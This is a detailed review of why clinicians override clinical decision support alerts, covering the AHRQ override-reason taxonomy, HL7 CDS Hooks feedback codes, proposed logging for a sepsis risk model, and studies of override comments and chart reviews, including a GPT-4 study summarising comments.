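The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded work on a shared classification of override reasons. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, began with reasons from 30 articles. Three health systems, two developers of decision support and one vendor of health records also supplied lists, which together contained 150 different reasons.

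The team drafted categories and interviewed four experts about them. Meanwhile, eight team members sorted the collected reasons into the draft categories to see whether the reasons fitted. After six more interviews, the team tried the resulting categories on free-text reasons from another study, but did not formally validate them.

The classification has six domains. The examples below come from a follow-up report, *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025).

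| Domain | Subdomains | Example of wording for users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice does not apply to the patient | 6 | "Previously tolerated" |
| Advice came in a poor context | 4 | "Not my role" |
| Recipient disputes the evidence | 4 | "Outdated evidence" |
| Concern about health outcomes | 4 | "Benefits outweigh risks" |
| Advice conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | 4 | "Patient prefers alternative" |
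| Advice is not convenient or feasible | 6 | "Too expensive for patient" |

The text of the 2024 report describes 27 subdomains. The later version has 28, because it adds one for patients who prefer an alternative. It also moves contraindications from the first domain to the fourth.

The classification covers far more than drug alerts, and it separates badly timed alerts from wrong ones, but none of its 28 subdomains concerns a risk estimate. For a physician who thinks a sepsis score of 0.25 is accurate but too low to act on, the closest options are "Not indicated", "Disagree" and "Risks outweigh benefits". A physician who thinks the score is wrong could choose any of the same three.

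The 2024 report also excludes software faults from its scope. A clinician might report a contraindication that the software missed because the patient's record was incomplete. The classification has a category for the contraindication, but it doesn't identify the gap in the record. A hospital can therefore use the classification to sort complaints, but needs other data to find their causes.

The 2025 report turns the subdomains into short phrases for the screen. In response to interviews, "Side effect not seen in prior treatment" became "Previously tolerated", and the vague "Wrong recipient" became "Not my role" or "PCP responsibility" (PCP means primary care physician). Some phrases have a blank, such as "Contraindication: ____", which the developer fills with likely examples before the alert goes live. Interviewees warned that the wording should not insult patients, who can increasingly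 read their own records.

Besides consulting its own workgroup, the team interviewed only four people about the wording, and no hospital had piloted it. Interviews can show that experts find a phrase clear, but not which phrase a tired nurse will choose or whether two nurses with the same objection will choose the same one.

### The opioid example

Boxwala and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which override reasons lead to a new threshold. An alert warns clinicians who prescribe high doses of opioids, but those treating patients after surgery often override it and choose the reason "Benefits outweigh risks". The hospital may respond by adjusting the alert threshold for short-term surgical pain and giving clinicians more guidance.

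This is a plausible use of override reasons. These clinicians are in effect saying that the harm ratio is different after surgery. The fix would also apply only to patients who have had surgery, so the warning would stay the same for other patients.

But the hospital could not find this pattern from the reason alone. "Benefits outweigh risks" does not mention surgery, so the hospital would also need to link each override to the patient's recent operations. The phrase is also a stock answer. Nine of the ten sites in Wright and colleagues' survey offered some version of it, and it accounted for 18% of the reasons given.

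Before raising the threshold, the hospital should look at surgical patients whose doses were just above it. It could count how many had dangerously slowed breathing and how many were still taking opioids months later. A higher threshold would be reasonable if these harms were rare, but not if they were common, because clinicians would then need the guidance.

### How a reason travels between systems

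The software that calculates a risk may come from a different company than the health record system. If so, the record system has to send the reason back to the software that produced the alert. HL7, an international organisation that writes standards for health data, publishes a standard for this exchange called CDS Hooks.

When a clinician does something in the record, such as opening a chart or ordering a drug, the record system sends a request to the outside service, which returns a "card" with a short message. The card can include suggested actions and a list of override reasons, each with a code for computers and a phrase for the user. If the clinician responds, the record system can send feedback to the service.

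According to HL7, the feedback must identify the card, give the outcome as "accepted" or "overridden", and record the time. A coded reason and a typed comment are optional. If the clinician ignores the card, the record system sends nothing, so the service cannot distinguish an ignored alert from a failure to send feedback.

HL7 added override reasons and feedback in version 2.0, as its *Change Log* records, but let each service choose its own codes. The 2025 AHRQ report therefore considered where a common set of codes should live. One candidate was LOINC, a widely used code system for tests and observations, but its codes represent questions, such as what a laboratory test's result is, and an override reason is an answer. SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms, would suit answers better, but adding terms to it takes a long time. The report suggests starting with HL7's own terminology,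 testing the codes in hospitals and then submitting improved ones to SNOMED CT.

The proposed standard would give codes to the 28 subdomains rather than to the phrases on the screen, because developers will keep inventing phrases. This makes hospitals easier to compare but loses detail, since "Contraindication: gastrointestinal bleeding" and "Contraindication: allergy" would share one code. CDS Hooks currently uses a data type called Coding, which holds a single code. The experts whom AHRQ's contractors consulted wanted it to use CodeableConcept, which can carry a general code together with more specific text. Even then, according to the report, the specific text would probably help the user but not reach the analyst. A hospital could avoid the problem by giving every phrase a local code and mapping those codes to the 28 subdomains later.

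HL7 has since acted on part of this by turning the AHRQ classification into a code system for trial use, *Non-Adherence Reason Codes* (2025), which is included in the ballot draft of CDS Hooks 3.0.0. The code system has the six domains, the 28 subdomains and a code for patients who refuse without giving a reason. HL7's *NonAdherenceReasonClinical* (2025) is a shorter selection of these codes for use at the point of care.

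Two of the new definitions don't match the AHRQ report. AHRQ's subdomain on risk and benefit covers judgements in either direction, but HL7's definition covers only cases where the recipient thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. The opioid example doesn't fit HL7's definition because it depends on a clinician choosing "Benefits outweigh risks".

Another AHRQ subdomain is for patients who have a good reason for the action the clinician *intended*, such as new symptoms that justify a repeat scan. HL7 defines the corresponding code to mean that the *recommended* action is already indicated or ordered. The AHRQ reason therefore describes an alert that was wrong, while the HL7 code describes advice that was right but redundant. Analysts who pooled data from hospitals using different definitions would mix up these two kinds of alert.

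Version 3.0.0 of CDS Hooks was close to publication in late 2026. HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026), generated on 24 November, lists a publication request and no errors. But HL7's *CDSHooks Response*, part of the same version, still uses the Coding type for override reasons and does not require a particular list of codes. The CDC (2026), the US public health agency, also has its own draft list of override reasons for software that applies its opioid guideline.

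### Lists, comments and compulsory answers

Coded reasons are quick to choose and easy to count, but they cover only the problems that designers expected. Clinicians can describe unexpected problems in free text, but few type any. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), clinicians chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides but typed an explanation for only 18. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found free text in just 0.6% of 6,551 overrides. Typed comments can be valuable, as the remarks on the blood pressure alert for kidney patients showed, but Wright and colleagues left them out of their survey because earlier work had found patients' private details, and sometimes passwords, in them.

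A form with both a list of reasons and a free-text box is probably best, provided that the typing is optional and the list is specific. If a risk model's alert displays the inputs that raised the score, the clinician could give much of the detail by tapping the misleading input instead of typing. "Abnormal result is usual for this patient" then becomes "creatinine is usually high in this patient", which the software can still count.

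Whether to require a reason is harder to decide. At the eight sites in the survey where reasons were optional, clinicians gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides. The length of the list doesn't explain the difference, since the two sites with three options had the lowest and highest rates, and the site with 100 options had a rate of 12%. How the screens looked may matter more, but Wright and colleagues had no data on that.

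When clinicians explain only 8% of their overrides, the reasons may come mainly from the most annoyed or the most careful staff. Requiring an answer removes that selection but can encourage careless answers. In earlier studies, clinicians who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters, and Wright and colleagues suspect that many pick the first item on a list. Requiring a reason may also change the clinician's decision.

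Some of AHRQ's interviewees thought clinicians would choose reasons more carefully if they believed someone would act on them. The 2025 report advises developers not to collect reasons when they have no good use for them.

As a compromise, a hospital could require a reason for a random one in ten overrides. The invented hospital in the worked example had 400 overrides in its lowest score band, 150 of them because of a chronic condition. A one-in-ten sample would have produced about 40 reasons, around 15 of them about chronic conditions. Clinicians would have had to give only a tenth as many reasons, and the sample would still have been large enough to prompt an analyst to check the charts, though not to find a fault that affected only a few patients. The hospital could also change the order of the options from month to month. If the most common reason was always whichever option came first,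 the answers would be poor evidence of why clinicians overrode the alerts.

### Accept, modify or reject

Many overrides are not complete rejections. In the survey, "will monitor or take precautions", "dose adjusted" and "agreement, though alert was overridden" together made up 45% of the reasons. If these clinicians did what they said, they followed at least part of the warning. A form that allows only acceptance or rejection counts all these responses as rejections, which makes the alert look worse than it was.

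A third response, "modify", would separate them. It can also help locate a threshold. Suppose a physician sees a sepsis score of 0.24 and orders a repeat blood test in two hours instead of starting antibiotics. A needless blood test does less harm than needless antibiotics, so a lower risk of sepsis is enough to justify it. If many physicians respond this way to scores between 0.20 and 0.30, the cutoff may be right for further testing but too low for treatment. The hospital could then use separate thresholds for testing and treatment instead of moving the one it has.

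CDS Hooks has no "modified" outcome. A service can partly compensate by listing the repeat test among its suggested actions, because the feedback identifies which suggestions the clinician accepted. If the clinician thinks of an alternative not on the card, the feedback can only record an override, perhaps with a comment.

### A form for a risk model

Similar reasons, such as "not applicable" and "not relevant", can have different causes, so each one needs its own check. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined two kinds of alert with override rates above 90%. One warned about pairs of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Prescribers overrode it because the interaction did not apply. The software looked for both drugs within 14 days, but the patients were not taking them at the same time, so the alert needed a different time window.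 The other warned about pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Prescribers often considered the risk clinically irrelevant because the patient's heart tracing was normal, so this alert needed a recent heart measurement as an input.

The invented hospital could build such checks into its sepsis form. The alert would show the score, the cutoff and the three inputs that raised the score most. The clinician could start the recommended tests and treatment, choose a different action or do nothing. Either of the last two responses would bring up this list:

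| Reason | Fault it suggests | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Risk too low to act on" | Threshold too low | Find the sepsis rate among patients who scored just above the cutoff, and compare it with the rate that the harm ratio requires |
| "Usual for this patient: ____" (tap an input) | Score too high for a group, or for one patient | Compare predicted and observed risk in patients with the same condition |
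| "Examined patient, infection unlikely" | Model lacks something the clinician can see | Compare sepsis rates after this reason and after acceptance, at similar scores |
| "Wrong or missing data: ____" (tap an input) | Faulty input | Compare the value the model used with the chart |
| "Already testing or treating" | Alert too late | Compare the time of the alert with the first culture or antibiotic order |
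| "Not my patient or role" | Wrong recipient | Check the user's role and the patient's care team at that time |
| "Does not fit the patient's goals" | Alert has no benefit for this patient | Look for an order for comfort care |
| "Other" or "No time to answer" | Unknown | Read any comments, and review a random sample of charts |

The San Diego form lacked the option "Risk too low to act on", which lets a physician accept the score but dispute the cutoff. The check may still support the existing cutoff. If 20% of patients just above it had sepsis, as the hospital's four-to-one ratio requires, the physicians would be weighing the harms differently from the hospital, and the hospital should discuss the ratio with them before changing anything.

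"Examined patient, infection unlikely" is the most ambiguous reason on the list. The clinician may have noticed something important at the bedside or may have missed the early signs of sepsis, and only the outcomes can distinguish the two. "No time to answer" lets hurried clinicians answer honestly, which should stop some of them from picking another reason carelessly.

Nobody has tested this wording either, but a hospital could do so before introducing the form by giving nurses and physicians short case descriptions, each with one known fault, and asking them to choose a reason. If they often chose "Usual for this patient" when the software had used another patient's blood result, the hospital would know that its categories overlapped.

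### What the log needs to contain

Most of the checks in the table need more data than the clinician's reason. The next table lists what the hospital should store for each alert and how much of this CDS Hooks feedback would contain, according to HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model*.

| Field | Why the analyst needs it | In the feedback? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score and threshold | To find the overrides near the cutoff | No |
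| Model version | To avoid mixing alerts from different models | No |
| Inputs shown, with their values | To check claims about wrong or unusual data | No |
| User's role | To find misdirected alerts | No |
| Response | To separate acceptance, modification and rejection | Accepted or overridden only |
| Reason and comment | To choose which fault to check first | Yes, if the clinician gave them |
| Alternative action | To see what the clinician did instead | Only if it was a suggestion on the card |
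| Time of alert and of response | To find late alerts and instant dismissals | Time of response only |
| Later outcome | To judge whether the alert or the clinician was right | No |

A hospital can still keep a full log despite these gaps. Each card can have a unique identifier, and the service can store the score, threshold, model version and inputs under that identifier when it sends the card. The feedback includes the same identifier, so the hospital can join the two records. The identifier is optional, but without it the record system sends no feedback. The standard also allows extra fields, which a hospital and its vendor could use to record the clinician's role.

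The service has to save the score and its inputs when the alert fires, because the model soon replaces the score and laboratory staff may correct a result hours later. An analyst who looked up the values afterwards could find a normal creatinine level and conclude that the clinician had invented the problem. The log should also include alerts that clinicians accepted or ignored, since several of the checks compare them with overrides.

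The outcome has to come from the patient's record days or weeks later. The hospital should store both a yes or no for sepsis and the evidence behind it, including the times of cultures, antibiotics and organ failure, because definitions of onset differ and a later analyst may need to apply a different one to the same alerts.

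## Records and chart reviews of overridden rule-based alerts

Researchers have studied override logs for more than a decade, nearly always for rule-based alerts. The oldest logs discussed below cover 2009 to 2011 and come from software that a Boston health network built for itself, so they are partly out of date. They still provide some of the best evidence on what clinicians record when they override an alert and whether it is true.

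### Angry comments and broken rules

A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, the Boston network now called Mass General Brigham, noticed by chance that some override comments were angry. The team looked into a few of the alerts and found faults. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then tested whether comments could reveal broken alerts systematically.

They collected free-text override comments from May 2015 to March 2017. In that time 282 rules fired at least once, and 120 of them drew ten or more comments. For each of the 120, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. She called a rule broken if it had fired even once contrary to its own stated logic. She called it improvable if it had at least once failed to account for an important fact in the chart. A second reviewer checked her conclusions.

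Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken, 13 were improvable and 45 were neither. The paper's figure for malfunctions, "26% of all rules", is the 75 broken or improvable rules divided by the 282 that fired. The other 162 rules had too few comments to be investigated, so the true share could be a good deal higher. But a single misfire was enough to count a rule as broken, so the figure doesn't measure how often these rules went wrong.

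One of the broken rules warned clinicians if a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had a potassium level below 3.0 or no potassium result in the past 90 days. One clinician commented that the warning was inappropriate because the potassium was 4.3. The rule also fired when the laboratory entered a word such as "hemolyzed", meaning a spoiled sample, where the software expected a number. An analyst who read only the comment might have suspected the cutoff, which was fine. After a repair, the alert fell from 977 firings a week to 474.

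Aaron and colleagues' other two cases also involved faults in the data or the logic. One rule triggered alerts to prescribe a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol under a different class. Another triggered alerts to order blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, including those who only used it as eye drops.

A misplaced cutoff would have been hard to find with these definitions. Suppose the potassium rule fired at 3.0 when 2.8 would have been a better limit. It would not have counted as broken, because it worked as written, and it would not have failed to account for anything in the chart. Some of the 45 rules that passed may therefore have had badly chosen thresholds.

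The 120 rules had 36,369 comments between them, more than many hospitals could read. Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of moving the faulty rules to the top of the list:

- Rank rules by how often an alert drew a comment at all.
- Rank them by the share of their comments that contained signs of frustration, using a hand-made list of words, phrases and punctuation.
- Rank them by the share of comments that a naive Bayes classifier flagged. This is a simple statistical model that learns from examples which words, and pairs of words, mark a comment as worth investigating. The reviewer labelled ten comments per rule to train it.

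| Ranking | Faulty rules among the first 20 | Ranking accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | About 12 | 0.50 |
| Frequency of comments | 8 | 0.49 |
| Word list | 16 | 0.72 |
| Classifier | 17 | 0.74 |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that a faulty rule appears above a sound one. What clinicians wrote in their comments helped identify faulty rules, but how often they commented did not. The classifier took much more work than the word list and was barely better, so the network dropped the classifier. The network's staff now get a daily email of every comment from the previous 24 hours, with the angry ones highlighted.

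The results probably overstate how well the last two methods work. The reviewer identified faulty rules by following up the comments on them, so he or she could easily have missed a faulty rule whose comments were polite or uninformative. Aaron and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings predict which rules a reviewer would investigate, and only indirectly which rules are faulty.

### Reading every comment, every day

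*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center made reading override comments routine. Clinicians at the two sites left 623,270 override comments. The paper gives the period as 30 months, but its dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41. Clinicians could also click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on each alert and add a comment for the team that maintains it. They left only 2,639 comments this way, but a larger share of these were useful. A frown with no comment did not help, because it could have been about the alert or the record system in general.

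Four cases show what the comments led to:

- An alert about a class of antidepressants that can interact with anaesthetics went live by mistake in a test version that fired for every adult. Complaints arrived within minutes, and the team fixed it within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in about 1.5 a day.
- An alert warned anaesthetists that a heart surgery patient had not received a beta blocker. A clinician commented that the patient had. The drug list lacked carvedilol again, and adding it cut the alert's firings by 97%.
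- Clinicians complained constantly that patients flagged by a new set of eight sepsis alerts were not septic. The team decided that the alerts gave too little explanation and added the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory results behind each one.
- An alert asked for the name of a patient's primary team. A clinician at a small hospital explained that patients there were not assigned to teams, and the network turned the alert off at that hospital.

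The sepsis case comes closest to a threshold problem but is the least conclusive. The override reason "My patient is not septic" could mean that the criteria were too loose, that the clinician could not see why the alert had fired, or that the clinician had missed something. The new display did not reduce the number of alerts, and the evidence that it helped is anecdotal.

Rubins and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 200 comments, half from overrides and half from the faces. In 19% the alert had fired wrongly, and in 14% it had reached the wrong person. The largest group, 22%, gave a clinical reason for the override, such as "Low BPs within normal limits for her". That comment describes a threshold misfire, because the limit was wrong for that patient. But the team took its categories from a checklist for designing alerts, which covers whether the right information reaches the right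 person at the right time, and classed the comment as a clinical exception rather than a failure. If fifty clinicians had written the same thing about one alert, their comments would have been a good argument for patient-specific limits, but these categories would have hidden the pattern.

The Boston team spends about an hour per working day reading comments, plus half an hour on charts when needed. Its clinicians left roughly 450 comments per working day, so the team has about eight seconds to read each one. At that speed, a team can notice a new complaint but is unlikely to notice that remarks about one cutoff are slowly accumulating.

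### Summaries by a language model

A language model can read override comments faster than people can. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, gave 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked it to group the reasons for rejecting each alert. Two physicians read the same comments and wrote their own summaries. Five experts then rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

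The model's summaries scored 3.4 for completeness, and the physicians' scored 2.7. Both scored 4.5 for accuracy, and the experts found no invented reasons. For usefulness, the model's summaries scored 4.0 and the physicians' scored 3.9. This difference is described in the abstract as significant, but it falls just short of the study's own cutoff for significance. Liu and colleagues estimated that summarising a year of comments on 195 alerts would cost about $8.

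The physicians made the kind of mistakes that tired readers make. Clinicians had rejected an alert recommending measures to prevent blood clots because the patient was "ambulatory", meaning up and walking. One physician left this reason out, and the other took it to mean that the patient was in an outpatient clinic. The model got it right, but it was sometimes too vague. It wrote "specific medical circumstances", which is true of almost any override, whereas one of the physicians noticed that an alert recommended a blood test at the wrong time.

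One of the eight alerts works much like an alert from a risk model. It fires when a child's early warning score, a total of points for signs of deterioration, is too high. GPT-4's summary lists several reasons clinicians rejected it, including that the child was stable or at baseline, that the child's emotional state was affecting the vital signs, and that the medical team was already at the bedside. The first reason suggests that the threshold is wrong for some patients, the second that an input is misleading, and the third that the alert came too late. Each problem needs a different fix, but the summary doesn't show which reason was most common because GPT-4 was asked for categories and examples but not for counts.

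Newer models would probably write better summaries, but even a perfect summary would leave out the children's scores. To decide whether to move the cutoff, the hospital would need to know whether clinicians gave "at baseline" as a reason mostly for children who scored just above it. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts.

### Clickbusters

Vanderbilt has also tried putting clinicians in charge of the repairs. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, describe Clickbusters, a programme in which 24 volunteers reviewed alerts during two three-month rounds in 2020. Each volunteer chose an alert and followed ten steps:

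1. Review the alert's logic.
2. Review how often it fires and how often clinicians accept it.
3. Look up its history.
4. See it as a user would.
5. Review the clinical evidence.
6. Identify improvements.
7. Discuss them with the people affected.
8. Build the change.
9. Test and release it.
10. Evaluate the result.

At step 4, override comments suggest what might be wrong, and at step 10 they help show whether the change worked. Volunteers earned points for each stage of the work, with more for burdensome or complicated alerts, and the winners received a "golden mouse" trophy and gift cards.

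Volunteers in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's Clickbusters programme reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts. They turned off 10, modified 42 and left 32 as they were. Weekly firings fell by 71,227, or about 15%, after adjustment for changes in how often untouched alerts fired. The medical center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) describes the eliminated firings as interruptive alerts, but that cannot be right, since only 42,982 alerts a week were interruptive before the programme began. Most of the others appeared without requiring a response.

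More than half of the reduction, 40,813 firings a week, came from turning off a single alert about chronic care management. The other 83 reviews together removed about 30,000. It is unclear how many of the changes began with an override comment. The programme counted firings but did not measure harm to patients, so the result does not show whether the hospital became safer. A prize for the most clicks removed could have encouraged volunteers to cut too much, but they left 32 alerts unchanged, which suggests that they used some judgement.

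Both hospitals are unusually well staffed for this work. Boston's team has two physicians with informatics qualifications, four application specialists and two data scientists, and Vanderbilt had about 70 clinicians trained to build alerts. A hospital without such staff could collect the same comments without ever acting on them.

### Kidney function just below a drug's cutoff

The clearest example of a threshold problem comes from an older study. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied alerts at 36 primary care practices in the Boston network from 2009 to 2011. The software used age, weight and a blood test to estimate each patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood. If the result was below 50 millilitres per minute and the clinician prescribed a drug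 that could be unsafe at that level, the software suggested a different dose or drug. Each drug had its own cutoff, such as 50 for the diabetes drug metformin and 30 for the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide.

The software produced 4,120 of these alerts, and clinicians overrode 3,221 (78.2%). The team reviewed the charts for 289 of the overrides, looking at six months of kidney results, the patient's history and notes, and any earlier attempts to use another drug. They judged 85 of these overrides (29.4%) appropriate.

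In most of those 85 cases, kidney function had briefly fallen below the drug's cutoff or stayed close to it. The alert followed its rule, which treated a single low result as a lasting decline.

Lowering the cutoff would not fix that. For example, one patient taking metformin might have successive kidney test results of 56, 54, 48 and 55, while another has 56, 52, 48 and 44. The software would warn about both at the third test, when each has a result of 48. A cutoff of 40 would silence both alerts, even though the second patient's kidneys are steadily getting worse. Requiring two low results in a row would produce no alert for the first patient and one for the second at the fourth test.

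That warning would come one test later than it does now. To limit the risk, the software could still alert at once if a single result were far below the cutoff, as might happen after a sudden kidney injury. For borderline cases, Cho and colleagues suggest the milder change of showing clinicians the recent trend. Both approaches keep the cutoff at 50 and change how the software decides that a patient has crossed it.

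Reviewers judged the other 204 overrides inappropriate. If the network had switched off every alert in the sample that clinicians overrode, it would have removed more than two valid warnings for each unnecessary one. Any relaxation should also be narrow. Only 2 of 26 overrides for nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, were appropriate, compared with 36 of 116 for metformin. About 5% of overrides for new prescriptions were appropriate, compared with about 35% for renewals. So the two-result rule might suit metformin renewals, but there is little support for applying it to nitrofurantoin or to new prescriptions.

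These percentages are less certain than they look. The sample came only from clinicians who had received more than 20 kidney alerts, and two-thirds of it came from the 25 who overrode most often. The reviewers agreed very well, but they applied criteria that their own group had written. In their 2014 study, Nanji and colleagues judged only 12% of kidney overrides appropriate. Nanji was also a reviewer for Cho and colleagues, so the difference between the two studies probably reflects different samples or criteria more than different people. Cho and colleagues did not follow the patients to see who was harmed.

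The clinicians' stated reasons did not reveal the problem with the rule. The form offered three specific reasons and "other", but had no specific option for a brief dip or a borderline result. Clinicians chose "patient has tolerated this drug in the past" in 180 of the 250 cases that the team analysed by reason. Reviewers judged 32% of those 180 overrides appropriate, compared with 30% of all 250, so knowing that a clinician had chosen that reason barely helped an analyst tell whether the override was appropriate.

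Clinicians chose the answer "new evidence supports therapy of this type" 20 times. Reviewers judged 8 of those overrides appropriate because the patient's kidney function was near the cutoff, or because the physician had first tried another drug or started with the lowest dose. In these 8 cases, the logged reason was not the one that justified the override. An analyst who took it literally would have looked for new research on the drugs without changing the rule.

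### A blood pressure cutoff

Free text did better with a more recent alert, the one about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. In the trial behind *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which ran from February 2021 to February 2022, the alert fired if a patient's systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) was above 140 at the current visit and had been above 140 at least once before in the past two years.

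The most common reason, given for 283 of the 742 overrides, was that the physician would repeat the measurement. A hospital could check that reason against the second readings. If most were below 140, the alert should fire only after a second reading. Readings that mostly stayed above 140 would mean that the alerts were correct and the physicians had only postponed the decision.

Some of the typed comments that *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* quotes are more specific:

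| Comment | What it disputes | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Repeat BP normal" | The first reading | Wait for a second reading |
| "home BP excellent", "white coat syndrome" | Readings taken in the clinic | Use home readings |
| "pt is elderly and within range of SBP <160" | The cutoff of 140 for older patients | Consider a separate threshold |
| "Does not have CKD" | The diagnosis of kidney disease | Correct the data or the definition |

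"White coat syndrome" is a rise in a patient's blood pressure caused by the visit itself. In the third comment, a clinician disputes a threshold outright and proposes another, which few comments in these studies do. The patients' average age was 74, so a different limit for older people would affect much of the group.

The comment doesn't show that 160 is a better limit, because the physician may have been following a guideline or a habit, or may have known something about that one patient. Comments were also rare and covered different subjects. Before creating a second threshold, it would be sensible to compare outcomes in treated and untreated older patients with pressures between 140 and 160.

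### Whether the recorded reasons are true

Clinicians often give no reason for overriding an alert. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 4.4 million medication alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, from June 2015 to December 2017. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them, close to the top of the range that Poly and colleagues found. The software made physicians choose from a menu before they could continue, but for 37.7% of overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected".

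Another 43.4% of the overrides had the reason "physician approved override", which records only that an override took place. Most of the remaining options, such as "physician clinical judgement" or "pharmacist reviewed allergy", recorded who had reviewed or approved the order. No option let a physician report that the dose limit was wrong or that the patient no longer took the other drug, so the 4.2 million responses the hospitals collected could not have identified a faulty threshold, even if every physician answered honestly.

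Physicians typed something for 13,461 overrides, or 0.3%. About 68% of those entries were meaningless characters, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". In some of the rest, physicians cited a protocol or a consultant's instruction.

Yet a meaningless reason usually did not indicate a careless decision. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 244 (79.5%) appropriate. Duplicate-drug alerts made up 80% of the total, but the pharmacists had picked similar numbers of most alert types. Weighting each type by how common it was would raise the proportion judged appropriate to about 87%. Overrides of drug allergy alerts were more worrying, with only 23 of 37 judged appropriate. For alerts about newly recorded allergies, only 16 of 37 were.

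The pharmacists also checked whether each alert had followed its own rule, and 80% had. All 40 egg allergy alerts in the sample fired as designed, and physicians were right to override 38 of them, mostly when ordering vaccines for children or fat emulsions for intravenous feeding. The egg allergy rule would not count as broken under the definition in *Cranky comments*. It warns about too many patients, a fault that a search for malfunctions could easily miss.

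When clinicians give a real reason for an override, reviewers can check it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the 2013 study of drug interaction alerts in the same Boston practices, sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. The team considered 338 of the overrides appropriate and searched the charts to see whether the records supported the reasons given. When the reason was monitoring, they looked for the right test within a set time, such as three weeks for the clotting test used with warfarin.

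| Recorded reason | What the reviewers looked for | Found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Will monitor as recommended" | The recommended test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | A changed dose, or monitoring if the alert named no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | Enough time on both drugs to judge | 63 of 78 (81%) |
| "Other", with no explanation | A possible reason in the notes | 70 of 80 (88%) |

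Statements about the past were more reliable than promises. When clinicians wrote that a patient had already taken both drugs, the chart usually confirmed it, but the tests they promised as monitoring were usually never done. When clinicians left the reason blank, the notes nearly always contained a plausible explanation, so a missing reason in a log is weak evidence that there was no reason.

An override reason can also be true but irrelevant. If a patient tolerated metformin for years while their kidneys were healthy, that is little evidence that the drug is safe once kidney function has declined. This may be why "tolerated in the past" did so little to distinguish good overrides from bad ones in the kidney study.

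The reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged the remaining 158 overrides, about a third, inappropriate. An expert panel classed certain drug combinations as too dangerous, and the team counted every override for those combinations as inappropriate without checking the chart for a justification, which some patients may have had. A 2018 review of hospital inpatients by Nanji and colleagues reached a similar overall result. Alsaidan and colleagues summarise its findings: clinicians overrode about 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and 60% of those overrides were appropriate.

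Most chart reviews cover only overrides, so they miss mistaken acceptances. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) covered both accepted and overridden medication alerts and found only 7.3% of 382 alerts clinically relevant. In the blood pressure trial, at least four patients seem to have received a prescription that their physician signed by mistake from inside the alert. One patient wrote to ask about losartan, a drug they had never taken, after finding it on a visit summary. An analyst who assumed that every accepted alert was correct would have counted these cases as successes.

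### Patterns in logs and facts in charts

A log covers every alert, so it can reveal patterns that no single chart contains. In the kidney study, 40 of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode 70% of theirs. More than two-thirds of the 25 most frequent overriders also frequently overrode other kinds of alert. Their overrides probably reflect their habits more than the cutoff for metformin. A hospital evaluating a threshold should therefore count the clinicians who object to it as well as the objections.

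Logs can also show when something changed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes how Mayo Clinic screened about 1,500 interruptive alerts from the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the eleven had been steady, and three had risen sharply. Staff showed the trends to a panel of more than thirty experts, who explained most of the steady ones. Several of these alerts existed to meet regulations, so the hospital could not simply remove them, even though clinicians overrode them 86% to 96% of the time.

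One of the three alerts that rose was for patients whose infection precautions did not match their infection. It surged in April 2023, mainly at one site. The panel didn't know the alert, and a technical group found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Staff interviews revealed a likely cause: the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. As *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* points out, a dashboard could show the rise but not explain it. Override reasons might have given an earlier clue, though Mayo's method did not use them.

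A chart can show what a log cannot, such as whether the patient was actually taking carvedilol, whether a low kidney result was temporary, and whether the clinician ordered the promised test. Charts also record what clinicians did after closing the alert. In the trial of the blood pressure alert, physicians who saw it made the recommended kind of order for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in a comparison group whose physicians never saw it, and their patients' blood pressure fell more. The log alone would make the alert look like a failure, because physicians usually dismissed it and signed only about a third of the orders they placed from inside it. Many of them had apparently taken the advice and then ordered the drug in their usual way.

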